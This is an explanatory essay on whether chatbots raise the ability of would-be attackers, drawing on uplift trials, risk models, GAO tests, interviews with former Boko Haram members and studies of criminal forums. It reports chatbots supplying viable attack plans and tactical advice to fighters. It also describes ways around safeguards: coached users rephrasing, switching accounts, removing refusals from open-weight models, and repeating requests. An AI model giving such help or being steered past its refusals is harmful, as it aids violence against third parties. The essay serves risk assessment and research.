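# Whether chatbots make people with harmful intentions more able to act on them

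## What it means to make someone more able to do harm

A chatbot is a product that lets people converse with a large language model, a program that has learned to write its own replies by training on very large amounts of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Most people use chatbots for ordinary things, but a few want to hurt somebody. Researchers, AI companies and governments have spent several years trying to determine whether chatbots make those few more able to do it. Companies base their decisions to release models partly on the answer. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) note in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all published policies that tie a model's release to risk thresholds.

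A chatbot can explain something dangerous without making a person more able to do harm, if that person would soon have found the same explanation elsewhere. Before chatbots, people could get such explanations from search engines, printed manuals, internet forums and knowledgeable acquaintances.

Doing harm takes an intention to hurt someone and the capacity to do it. Capacity is everything the person needs besides the intention: knowledge, skill, materials, a plan, a way to avoid detection, and the persistence to carry on when things go badly. Criminologists make a similar distinction. In *Opportunity makes the thief. Really? And so what?* (2012), Ronald Clarke treats crime as the result of a motivated offender meeting an opportunity. Ekblom and Tilley add in *Going equipped* (2000) that offenders can use an opportunity only if they have the resources for it.

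The parts of capacity need to be considered separately because one cannot replace another. Someone with an excellent plan but no materials cannot carry it out, and a better plan will not change that. Help raises the chance of success only if it addresses what was holding the person back. People also know how a task is done without being able to do it more often than is generally expected, because much skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to pass on in words.

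### A dismissed employee

A mild example is a technician who is angry about being dismissed and wants to break into their former employer's computer system and do some damage.

A chatbot could give the technician general knowledge, such as how companies usually arrange their networks. It could also substitute for some of the skill. Breaking into a computer consists largely of typing, and a chatbot can write the commands and code to type, so being told how to do it is closer to being able to do it than in laboratory work, which requires manual practice. A chatbot could also put the steps of a plan in order, point out what the technician forgot, and encourage the technician to keep trying after repeated failures.

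It could not supply a way in, and in older cases that mattered most. Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues (2005), in *Insider Threat Study*, examined 49 acts of computer sabotage that current or former staff committed against American organisations between 1996 and 2002. At the time of the attack 43% of the saboteurs still had authorised access. Another 26% had left, but their employers had never closed their accounts. So about seven in ten did not have to get past a disabled account at all, and 61% used only fairly unsophisticated methods. Technical advice would have solved a problem that most of these people did not have. (The cases come from news reports, court records and Secret Service files, so the study misses anyone who was good enough to escape notice, and company systems have changed a great deal since.)

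In the same cases, however, 76% of the saboteurs tried to conceal who they were or what they had done, and system logs still helped to identify 70% of them. A chatbot could have made them better at hiding.

A recent prosecution is similar. On February 18, 2025, a Washington software company dismissed the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter during an online meeting. Over the next several hours they deleted about 96 databases of US government information, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virginia Man*, published when a jury found Sohaib guilty in May 2026. Muneeb had pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud the month before, according to the department's case page, *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. According to its *Two Virginia Men Arrested for Conspiring to Destroy Government Databases* (2025), court documents in the case against Muneeb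 allege that about a minute after deleting one of the databases, he asked an AI tool how to clear the records that such deletions leave. The brothers had already deleted that database using the access and knowledge of the systems they had from their jobs, and both had pleaded guilty to computer offences ten years earlier.

The chatbot might also change whether the technician still wants to do it. Keeney and colleagues found that revenge was a motive in 84% of their cases and that 85% of the saboteurs had not considered how severe the consequences could be. A reply that spelled out those consequences or suggested an employment lawyer might dissuade the technician, while one that agreed the employer deserved it might persuade the technician to go ahead.

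### Uplift and the baseline

Researchers use the word *uplift* for the difference between what a person can achieve with a model and what the same person can achieve with other sources. The *baseline* is what the person would have had without the model. Gupta and colleagues measure uplift against a baseline of public tools alone, which in their study meant the internet through a traditional search engine.

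Not everyone uses the word this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting definitions among leading AI organisations, including OpenAI's occasional use of "uplift" for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human user in the comparison. The paper also objects that the word implies improvement, while an effect can be zero or negative. A definition has to allow for negative effects, because a chatbot that gives fluent but wrong instructions can leave someone worse off than an hour of searching would have.

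The size of the uplift, and even its direction, depends on the baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 15 in 100 people in the technician's position would succeed with a chatbot's help. The table compares that figure with the success rates for four things they might have used instead.

| Baseline | Succeed with the baseline | Succeed with the chatbot | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
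| No help | 2 in 100 | 15 in 100 | +13 points | 7.5 |
| Search engine | 10 in 100 | 15 in 100 | +5 points | 1.5 |
| Forum that answers questions | 12 in 100 | 15 in 100 | +3 points | 1.25 |
| Knowledgeable friend | 25 in 100 | 15 in 100 | −10 points | 0.6 |

The chatbot is the same in every row, but someone could quote the top row to call it dangerous or the bottom row to call it harmless. Which row is relevant depends on the people in question. An isolated person with no technical friends belongs higher up the table than a member of an organised group.

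Controlled trials have to choose which resources the comparison group can use. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), that group had Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Its members could read forums but not post on them, and the researchers blocked email and messaging, so they could not ask other people for help online. Everyone in the trial also had a fully equipped laboratory, so the results bear on knowledge and skill and hardly at all on obtaining materials or avoiding detection.

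Search engines are harder to use as a comparison now that they include language models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had their comparison group avoid the AI summaries that Google places above its results, which people searching at home see by default. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models, warns that AI inside search engines and AI-written web pages both make the comparison less clean. Allowing the summaries would probably shrink the measured effect, because the trial would then measure what a chatbot adds to a search engine that already includes a language model, rather than to one without.

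Another choice is which stage of planning to study. Gupta and colleagues separate *generative* uplift, where the model helps create a plan from scratch, from *revisionist* uplift, where it helps improve a plan the person already has. They estimated generative uplift by comparing people who planned with the model from the start with people who planned without it. For revisionist uplift, they had one group plan without the model on one day and revise with it on another, then compared the two versions. Because nobody revised a plan without the model, the revisionist estimate combines any gain from the model with any gain from taking a second look.

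### Difference and ratio

The last two columns of the table show the two measures that trials report. The difference is the success rate with the chatbot minus the success rate without it. The ratio is the first rate divided by the second. In the search-engine row, the rates are 15% and 10%, so the difference is 5 percentage points and the ratio is 1.5. If the chatbot has no effect, the difference is 0 and the ratio is 1.

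They can give very different impressions of the same chatbot. Take two more invented cases:

- On a hard task, success rises from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000. The ratio is 4 and the difference is 0.3 points.
- On an easy task, success rises from 500 in 1,000 to 700 in 1,000. The ratio is only 1.4, but the difference is 20 points.

For every thousand attempts, the chatbot adds 3 successes on the hard task and 200 on the easy one. The ratio is higher for the hard task because its starting rate is so low. (On the easy task the ratio can't exceed 2, since nobody can succeed more than 100% of the time.) A claim that chatbots make people "four times as likely" to manage something therefore means little without the starting rate. Ratios can also mislead when the counts are small. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 4 of 77 people with chatbots completed the main sequence of tasks, against 5 of 76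 without. The ratio is 0.79, which looks like a drop of about a fifth, but the difference is one person.

### From one person to the total harm

Uplift describes what happens to a person who tries. The harm to everyone else also depends on how many people try and on what a success does. A simple expression puts these together:

**added harm = people who intend harm × share who try × change in their chance of success × damage per success**

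The change in the chance of success is the *difference* from the table, not the ratio. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 dismissed employees want to damage a former employer's system and 10% of them try. If a chatbot raises their chance of success from 10% to 15%, there are 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5 extra break-ins. Each costs the employer $20,000, so the added harm is $100,000.

Risk researchers use fuller versions of the same idea. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) bases its estimate on the expected number of attempts, the damage per success, and the chance of success with and without an AI assistant. That chance depends on how much time a person puts in, so the estimate accounts for persistence. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers, the attempts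 each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. They estimate the risk with little or no use of AI, then ask experts how much AI changes each number. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out this procedure in general form.

The main weakness of the expression above is that it holds everything fixed except the chance of success, although a chatbot could raise or lower any of the four factors. Subtracting the total harm without the chatbot from the total harm with it accounts for all four. Without the chatbot, the thousand employees produce 100 attempts, 10 successes and $200,000 of damage. If the chatbot raises the chance of success to 15% as before, but also talks some people out of trying, so that the share who try falls from 10% to 6%, there are 60 attempts, 9 successes and $180,000 of damage. Total harm falls even though everyone who tries has become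 more able. If the chatbot instead emboldens people and the share who try rises to 12%, there are 18 successes and $360,000 of damage.

The factors also affect one another. Clarke mainly argues that easy opportunities draw in people who would otherwise have done nothing. Germany put steering locks on every car, old and new, and car theft fell at once and stayed down. England put them only on new cars, and thieves moved to older ones. If the wish to steal had been fixed, the German thieves should have turned to other crimes, but Clarke reports that later studies mostly found little such displacement. He concludes that more opportunities mean more crime and can tempt generally law-abiding people, especially at work, though he concedes that the evidence for these claims needs strengthening. If he is right, a chatbot that makes a break-in *look* easy could increase the share of people who try,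 whether or not it raises anyone's chance of success.

Consistent with this, Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack and found that no single factor accounted for most of the estimated increase in risk. AI appeared to make attacks more likely to succeed, increase their number, and help attackers reach larger or better-defended victims. The estimates came from experts and from language models simulating experts, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The human experts' estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chance of success. Part of the difference arises because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the other quantities have no such limit. But the chance of success is also the factor that controlled trials can measure, while estimates of the other three remain mostly guesswork.

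The expression also shows when a small change matters. If a million people try a petty fraud, raising their chance of success by 0.1 percentage points adds a thousand victims. If only 50 people attempt an attack that would kill 10,000, the same increase adds 500 expected deaths, even though by far the most likely outcome is that no extra attack succeeds. Changes this small are very hard to detect in experiments. A trial would need more than 20,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% by the usual statistical standards, and Hong and colleagues had 153 in total. A trial that finds no significant effect can rule out a large uplift among people like its participants, but not a small one that would matter for the worst kinds of attack.

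Researchers disagree about whether chatbots give practical help with violence when asked, and about how much that help adds to what the same person could have got from a search engine, a manual or an acquaintance. They also disagree about whether the conversation itself makes a person more or less willing to do harm.

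## The view that chatbots give dangerous practical help

People who hold this view can accept that a determined person would find the same information online, and still argue that a chatbot saves that person much of the work of finding, understanding and applying it. They can cite GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released by the US Government Accountability Office in November 2026, which reports that covert investigators got viable attack plans from common AI platforms. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In July 2026, the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich published interviews in which former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist movement, described using chatbots to help with weapons and attacks.

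### Five places to get help

Suppose the dismissed technician gets stuck on an error message. If the technician pastes it into a chatbot, the chatbot replies within seconds about that particular system, then does the same with the next message. A printed manual explains how such systems usually work, but the technician has to figure out how this one differs. A search engine finds pages about the same message in other versions of the software. Somebody on a forum might know the answer but take two days to give it, and the question would show strangers what the technician is up to. A friend in computer security could see the problem by looking at the screen, if the technician dared to ask.

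| | Printed manual | Search engine | Online forum | Human accomplice | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the information | The reader must get a copy and find the right page | Quick, but the answer may lie scattered over many pages | Depends on who is there and what they know | Quick, if the accomplice knows the subject | Quick and in one place, unless the chatbot refuses |
| Fitting it to the situation | Left to the reader | Left to the reader | Possible, from what the user posts | Good: the accomplice can see the situation | Good, but only from what the user describes or shows |
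| Follow-up questions | None | A new search each time | Slow, and sometimes nobody answers | As long as the accomplice is willing | Immediate, at any hour |
| Correcting mistakes | None | Only if the user suspects one | Other members may object | The accomplice can watch and step in | Can catch mistakes the user reports, and can add new ones |
| Encouragement | Whatever the text contains | Little | Sometimes a lot, sometimes mockery | Strong, though a friend may also talk the person out of it | Always available, though the chatbot may also discourage |
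| Risk of being noticed | The copy is evidence | Leaves a search history | Members, moderators and police may read the posts | The accomplice may talk, or be an informer | Nobody else is present, but the company may keep and review the conversation |

A skilled accomplice is better than a chatbot at most of these things, and can also lend tools, supply materials and demonstrate skills that are hard to put into words. But a chatbot offers something like an accomplice's answers without the user having to find and trust one.

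Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism law for the British government, has made nearly the same comparison. According to Computer Weekly, he thinks a chatbot could spare an attacker from downloading manuals, make complicated instructions easier to follow, and give technical advice that would otherwise require a specialist contact. But he expects the gains to be "incremental rather than dramatic", and to matter more for lone attackers than for organised groups. Juelich told AFP, in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that jihadists have long been able to learn from the internet and experienced commanders, but that chatbots are new in giving them step-by-step instructions and letting them ask specific questions.

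Some sceptics accept part of this view. In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (2026), Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin agree that AI lets terrorist groups research targets and methods at a level that conventional search engines did not allow.

The table's columns also overlap in practice. Followers of extremist groups regularly ask how AI can help them plan attacks, according to *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), and the Boko Haram members Juelich interviewed had human trainers who taught them how to use chatbots. For such people, the relevant comparison is between a network of contacts with a chatbot and the same network without one.

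### What a model knows and what it will say

Adam Hadley made a fuller case in July 2026 in *CTC Sentinel*, a journal on terrorism published at the US military academy at West Point. Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting technology. Hadley first distinguishes the information a model contains from the information it will give to somebody with terrorist intentions.

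A model's knowledge limits how much help it can give. Hadley expects that limit to keep rising, because developers have good reasons to want models that reason like doctoral chemists, and such models will also understand explosives. A model's willingness to help determines how much of that knowledge reaches the user. Developers can test and correct that willingness between releases, so Hadley considers it the fairest basis for judging them.

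Hadley wants testers to measure willingness and uplift separately, because a model can do badly on one and well on the other. A model that agrees to everything but gets the chemistry wrong will score very badly on a test that counts refusals, but its user may get nothing that works. A model that refuses nine requests in ten but answers the tenth correctly might do more damage. In his organisation's pilot benchmark, around a third of replies gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. However, the benchmark compared texts, and people differ in what they can do with a text.

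Counting refusals also understates what a persistent user can get. If a chatbot refuses a certain request four times in five, someone who asks once has a 20% chance of an answer. If each attempt were independent, someone who asks five times would have a chance of 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses once will often refuse again, and the company may close the account. But a safeguard that stops most single requests may still stop a much smaller share of the people who make them.

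Once developers publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, they can no longer control whether it refuses requests. Other people can remove the model's tendency to refuse and share the altered copy. Somebody who runs that copy on their own computer has no account to lose and no company reading the conversation, so the chatbot's entry in the last row of the table no longer applies.

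### Small gains that add up

Hadley argues that a chatbot can help a person with harmful intentions through small pushes that compound over a long exchange. A chatbot that refuses to provide the one paragraph that would enable someone to build a weapon may still correct a misunderstanding, refine the reasons for choosing a target, remove a hesitation, or treat the project as worth taking seriously. The usual objection is that the information was already on the internet, but Hadley replies that this assumes the danger lies in a single decisive disclosure.

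Small improvements at each step of a plan can greatly increase the chance that the whole plan succeeds. Suppose a plan has ten steps, a person has an 80% chance of getting each one right, and a mistake at any step ruins the plan. The chance of completing all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If a chatbot raises the chance at each step to 85%, the chance of completing all ten rises to 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Someone who examined the chatbot's answers one by one would find only a slight improvement each time, even though the person is now almost twice as likely to succeed.

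Errors compound in the same way. If the chatbot improves nine steps as before but gives confident, wrong advice on the tenth and halves the chance of getting it right, the total falls to about 9%, which is worse than no chatbot at all. The gain also shrinks if something other than know-how is holding the person back. Suppose the plan requires materials that the person has only one chance in twenty of obtaining. The rise from 11% to 20% then becomes a rise from about 0.5% to 1%. (Real people can also retry a step they got wrong, so a chatbot that keeps someone from giving up might matter more than any of its technical answers.)

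If Hadley is right, safeguards that judge one request at a time will miss much of the help, because many of the requests look harmless. This is a serious problem for developers, but it also weakens the argument, since the harmless-looking pieces are the ones a search engine supplies most easily. The chatbot's added help would then be saving time and fitting the pieces together, which would have to be measured over whole conversations. The pilot benchmark cannot measure this because Tech Against Terrorism asked each question once, with no follow-up. Hadley therefore treats the results as a lower bound. That is a fair reading of the refusal figures, but the claim that small gains compound, though plausible, remains untested by the benchmark.

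Hadley also worries more about individuals who radicalise themselves, mostly online, than about organisations that direct their members to use AI. His organisation has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. Similarly, Hall judges that lone attackers have more to gain. Juelich's study, the most detailed account so far of violent people using chatbots, is about an organisation, however.

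### What former Boko Haram members described

Nigeria has been fighting a jihadist insurgency since 2009. Juelich uses "Boko Haram" to mean both Islamic State West Africa Province, which is aligned with Islamic State, and its rival faction, Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). Her report, *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*, takes its title from a remark by a former commander. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published it on July 10, 2026.

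Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. People who have left such a group don't readily discuss its methods, and Juelich says in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that it took a lot of trust building even though she had been working on the case for almost a decade. Before the interviews, researchers had mostly relied on what jihadists left behind in forums and messaging channels. Until recently, experts believed that the groups used AI largely for propaganda and recruitment.

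The former members described much broader use. They named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and according to HSToday, they used these tools at every stage of an operation. Before an attack, they asked for help identifying captured military equipment, repairing weapons and refining explosive devices. During operations they asked about changing tactics, and afterwards they used the tools to review what had gone wrong. One said that AI had made the group's explosives more powerful. Another recalled an attack in which 60 of 200 fighters died, and said that the group had learned from AI when to send a much smaller force.

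In the best-documented example, members of the group wanted to use a motorcycle stunt they had seen in a film to get past an army defence. Ingram recounts in *The handler was the app* that a chatbot gave them instructions that took account of the motorcycles they had and the obstacle they faced. The group's own mechanics then modified the motorcycles, and the riders practised until they stopped falling. A former member told Juelich that they could do the stunt at the next attack, eNCA reports.

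Both factions made this kind of use routine. Foreign operatives, some with links to Islamic State, trained selected commanders, supplied laptops and set up accounts. In *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, Chow (2026) relays a former commander's account of a workshop where dozens of members sat around a big screen while outside trainers coached them. The commander had never seen OpenAI's logo before. HSToday reports another account of a session for about 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters.

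The factions also created specialist AI units behind the front line. These units managed paid subscriptions on several platforms, questioned the chatbots and turned the replies into advice for commanders. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed questions up and waited for answers. Juelich argues that this arrangement lets a group keep its ability to use AI after individual members are gone, and that armed groups now teach AI use through the same channels they already used to share weapons skills and drone expertise.

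Chatbots sometimes refused questions about weapons, explosives and attack planning. The former members called the refusals manageable. Trained users found ways around them, asked the outside trainers for help, or switched to another account.

Juelich's claims about the size of the effect are more careful than those in some of the headlines. Her interviewees repeatedly reported practical gains, but she did not measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that any attack would have been impossible without it. She found that the group's use of AI remained conventional, although some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons. She concludes more firmly that terrorist groups have adopted AI faster and more systematically than experts thought, and that safeguards did not reliably stop them.

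### How much the interviews can establish

The conclusion about adoption is fairly well supported. Members of two rival factions, who had received training through different contacts, gave similar accounts. Juelich averaged about two interviews per person, which left room to revisit doubtful points. Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find.

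The interviewees' accounts still depend on memory. According to eNCA, the study covers the use of AI from 2023 through 2024, and only one interviewee could speak about 2025, so most people were describing events from at least several months before, and some from more than two years before. Chow dates the workshop only to "2023 or 2024". Some accounts may also be second-hand, since ordinary fighters received answers through the chain of command. One former member quoted by HSToday talks about what "they" would ask the AI. Someone in that position would know that advice had come down and that commanders attributed it to a chatbot, but not what the chatbot had written. The conversations would show that, and how often the chatbots refused or got things wrong.

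Uplift is harder to infer from the interviews, because Juelich had no comparison group. The members compare the time before AI with the time after it, but other things changed too. Foreign trainers arrived, bringing equipment and presumably their own experience. The group had also just lost 60 of 200 fighters, which gave it an obvious reason to try smaller forces, whatever a chatbot advised. Even the member who credited AI with the stronger explosives said the group had first "studied" the problem.

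Under the factions' rules, only some commanders received training, so a researcher with good records could check whether their units improved more than those of the other commanders. The comparison would be imperfect because the factions chose whom to train, and probably chose their more capable people, but it would measure uplift better than anyone's recollection.

The group was also unusually well placed to use advice. According to CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*, which draws on reporting by The New Humanitarian, the AI teams included bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. Such people can recognise a bad answer before acting on it, and they already had materials, workshops and places to practise. As experts, they had less to learn from a chatbot, so any help it gave added to considerable existing skill. But they also had nearly everything else they needed, so they could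 put a useful answer into practice at once.

The claim that chatbots make people more able to do harm is perhaps most believable for captured equipment. A fighter with an unfamiliar weapon may not know what to type into a search engine, and the group's own specialists may never have seen one like it. The chatbot would then be supplying knowledge the group lacks about a weapon it already has. A patient search might have supplied the same knowledge, but the interviews don't show how long that would have taken.

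Companies generally respond to such worries by saying that they build safeguards into their chatbots. They could also point out that the fighters in the study were mostly describing products from 2023 and 2024, and that the safeguards may have improved since. Juelich accepts that this is possible and did not test whether the same methods would work on current chatbots. She says companies should test their products against people who behave as these groups did, sharing methods, getting coaching, switching accounts and coming back after a refusal. Models have also become much more capable since 2024, so the safeguards now have more to block.

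Some of the requests would have got past almost any safeguard. A question about a motorcycle jump, for example, looks like one a stunt rider would ask. Juelich told AFP that she would not necessarily expect chatbots to refuse that sort of request, but that the safeguards should have worked for explosives and had not.

The GAO's more recent tests suggest that the chatbots' age alone does not explain the failures, since investigators could still get viable attack plans from leading chatbots in 2026. The tests show what the chatbots would provide, but they do not show whether a person with only such a plan could carry it out, or could have made an equally good one with a search engine.

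## The view that chatbots add little to what was already available

Sceptics can accept that chatbots will write attack plans. They argue that people could already find most of the information in such plans, that lack of knowledge seldom stopped them, and that most attackers choose methods that need little expertise. According to Computer Weekly's *Terrorist potential of generative AI ‘purely theoretical’*, Jonathan Hall wrote in 2025 that the terrorist threat from generative AI remained "purely theoretical" without more evidence of use. Even Hadley, who now argues that small gains add up, told The Guardian in July 2025 that terrorists were using AI to speed up their existing activities rather than to transform their capabilities (ADF Magazine, 2026).

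### Public, but often wrong

Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian review the planning tasks that AI could help with, such as translation and research on targets, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a 2026 brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They note that much of the information is already online, and that AI mainly organises it faster and fits it to the user. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin similarly note in *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats* that terrorists have been able to scout targets from a laptop for years. If someone could have found the same material without a chatbot, using one only saves them time.

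That depends on how good the public material was, and some of it was terrible. Kenney (2008), in *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy*, a report to the US Justice Department, describes spending most of a day going through online bomb-making manuals with an explosives adviser to the British and American governments. One manual claimed to be the work of university-educated experts. The adviser compared them to schoolboys just starting chemistry. They confused one substance with another and ran separate recipes together. For every recipe that worked, the adviser reckoned, four or five were rubbish. A novice could not tell which was which, and anyone who could tell would hardly need the manual. (Kenney warns that one expert and a handful of manuals settle nothing.)

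Sceptics can cite errors in online instructions as a reason not to panic about the internet, but those errors also weaken the claim that the information was already available. A novice who finds five recipes, four of them wrong, does not have the information in any useful sense. Picking at random gives a 20% chance of starting with the right one. If a chatbot identified the right recipe half the time (an invented figure), that chance would rise to 50% without the chatbot supplying any new instructions. The chatbot could also confidently repeat the incorrect ones.

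Accurate information was public too. Kenney mentions an experienced plotter who used standard reference books of the kind libraries hold. But a reader has to know which book to consult and be able to understand it, so the objection that the information is already on the internet is much stronger for trained people than for novices.

### What manuals could not teach

Kenney thought that even correct instructions would not have been enough. For the same report, Kenney interviewed 57 people in Britain and 31 in Spain and its North African enclave of Ceuta, including Islamic activists, militants, police and intelligence officers. Kenney uses two Greek words for what terrorists have to learn. *Techne* is technical knowledge that an author can write down in small logical steps, and it is the same everywhere. *Mētis* is a knack that people gain through repeated practice, and it varies from place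 to place. It is similar to tacit knowledge but also includes cunning and street sense. A former London police official illustrated the difference with flat-pack furniture, which is much harder to put together from the leaflet the first time than after you have built a piece before.

Kenney's best example is a comparison of two British plots in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010), a short account of the same research. The men who tried to set off car bombs in London and Glasgow in 2007 included medical doctors, but their bombs failed. The men who bombed the London transport system in 2005 had far less education, but two of them had trained in Pakistan, and they had lived in Britain long enough to travel and get what they needed without attracting police attention.

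Experienced fighters can also fail because they lack local knowledge. Two of the September 11 hijackers had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia, and al-Qaeda originally meant them to be pilots. They struggled with English and needed help to rent an apartment in California. The men who replaced them as pilots had lived in Germany for years.

Skill can also disappear when the people who have it die. Broekaert and Clarke, in *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, describe how Islamic State's engineers made its vehicle bombs steadily more lethal through trial and error. Towards the end of the battle for Mosul in 2017, the quality of the bombs fell, mainly because many of those engineers had died. The group was also losing the city, so a shortage of workshops and supplies may explain some of the decline.

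Practice is risky for anyone hiding from the police, because someone may notice each rehearsal. Groups that rehearse less are less likely to be noticed but make more mistakes, which can also alert the police. In a later article, *Beyond the Internet*, Kenney (2010) argues that the internet spreads technical knowledge well but practical knowledge badly, which may be why al-Qaeda used so little of the internet's potential for training.

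However, Kenney studied documents, which readers cannot ask questions. In a 2004 British plot, the conspirators tested two devices, and the second failed, which Kenney counts as useful feedback. A plotter with a chatbot, unlike one with only a manual, could describe the failed test and ask why it failed. Byman and Subrahmanian accept that AI can help people work through problems in this way, and they cite assessments in which advanced models beat trained experts at narrow tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory procedures. If a chatbot reduced the number of rehearsals a plotter needed, there would also be fewer opportunities to catch the plotter.

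A chatbot can diagnose only what the user notices and reports, and noticing is part of the skill a novice lacks. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, people with chatbots did no better at the main sequence of tasks than people without them. However, one can overstate how much practice matters. Kenney acknowledges that the bombers who struck Casablanca in 2003 and Cairo in 2005 reportedly worked from downloaded instructions, though nobody seems to know whether they practised first. He describes the destructive effect of such bombs as limited, but he reports 45 deaths in Casablanca.

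### Simple methods that already work

Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks over the last decade, according to Byman and Subrahmanian. They think most terrorist groups are conservative about technology, because a new weapon that fails wastes money, embarrasses the group and may lead the police to everyone involved. They therefore expect AI to make lower-level actors modestly more competent, not to cause a surge of sophisticated attacks.

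Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin reach a similar conclusion through affordance theory. An affordance is something a tool or place allows a particular user to do, whether or not anybody designed it for that. A tree can be food for one animal and an escape route for another. Terrorists are good at finding hidden affordances in ordinary things. The Provisional IRA, for example, discovered that a cheap gadget made for motorists suited its bombs. A chatbot that gives fluent but wrong instructions would have a *false* affordance, meaning that it seems to provide help that it cannot.

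To judge generative AI, the three authors take two existing lists of what makes a technology attractive to violent people, 19 features in all, and reduce them to three. Capability is what the tool can do, availability is how easily a terrorist can use it, and effect is what its use achieves. (Nobody has tested either list against data, as the authors admit.)

Generative AI is widely available because it is cheap and easy to use, but it usually requires internet access, and only 13% of people in Chad were online in 2025. The authors find that it makes research and propaganda more efficient, but they find little evidence that anybody has used it to develop a workable new method of attack. They also doubt that more propaganda will win many more recruits, because people ignore most of what they see and everyone else is producing more content too.

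They also point to earlier false alarms. In 2009 President Obama warned that terrorists could attack with "a few key strokes on the computer". They know of no destructive cyberattack since then that anyone can confidently attribute to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, terrorists have killed people with knives and vehicles. Money and attention spent on imagined attacks can't be used to prevent likely ones.

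Some jihadist advice on AI supports the sceptics. In June 2025 Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan declared AI a personal religious duty in its English-language magazine, then retracted the declaration. One of the magazine's suggestions was to ask a chatbot for ideas for a modest-fashion business. Broekaert and Clarke found that the magazine's writers had a shallow understanding of the technology.

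But the evidence for "efficiency, not transformation" was thin. Glazzard and colleagues cite a systematic review of 28 studies of AI and terrorism, only one of which discussed the benefits of easier access to information, and only in passing. They also report that the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer thought jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI because they had no operational need for it. Their article came out in May 2026, and in interviews that Juelich published two months later, former Boko Haram members described operational needs for generative AI. The conclusion about efficiency may still be right, but Hegghammer's observation does not hold for that group.

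The 80% figure covers both guns, which many people can use with little training, and bombs, whose construction Kenney describes as a craft that novices usually get wrong. So it cannot show that good advice would make no difference to most attacks. Byman and Subrahmanian themselves say that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience, poor tradecraft or bad logistics. A chatbot could catch a gap in the logistics, though it can't do much about stress.

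A "modest" rise in competence may still be a concern, since simple attacks are much more common than elaborate ones. Byman and Subrahmanian agree that small gains matter where lone attackers are already a threat.

### What people on criminal forums do with AI

If chatbots help beginners anywhere, it should be in computer crime, where the chatbot can write the code. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, looked for signs of this on underground forums. They searched a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts for terms such as "GPT" and "prompt", and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 10, 2025.

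Two of the researchers read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics that a statistical model had identified. A language model running on their own computers selected the remaining 2,603 as relevant to coding with AI. About a fifth of the threads it selected had nothing to do with the subject, and when it sorted threads into categories it was almost always wrong. AI coding also looked much more common in its selection than in the random sample, so relying on the language model alone would have produced a misleading result.

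Most of the successful uses were mundane, such as generating blogs in bulk to collect advertising money, writing e-books, running social media bots and keeping up conversations in romance scams. Some people sold fake nude images of real women, which the researchers consider a more urgent problem than hacking. People who could already program used chatbots much as other programmers do, to check errors and write routine code.

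Hacking lessons for beginners mostly failed. Sellers advertised "dark AI" chatbots, supposedly free of restrictions and built for crime, and many forum members asked for free access, but hardly any described achieving anything with them. People claiming to be the developers of one well-known product eventually admitted that it was just an unrestricted version of an ordinary chatbot. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new software weakness or meaningfully improve malicious software.

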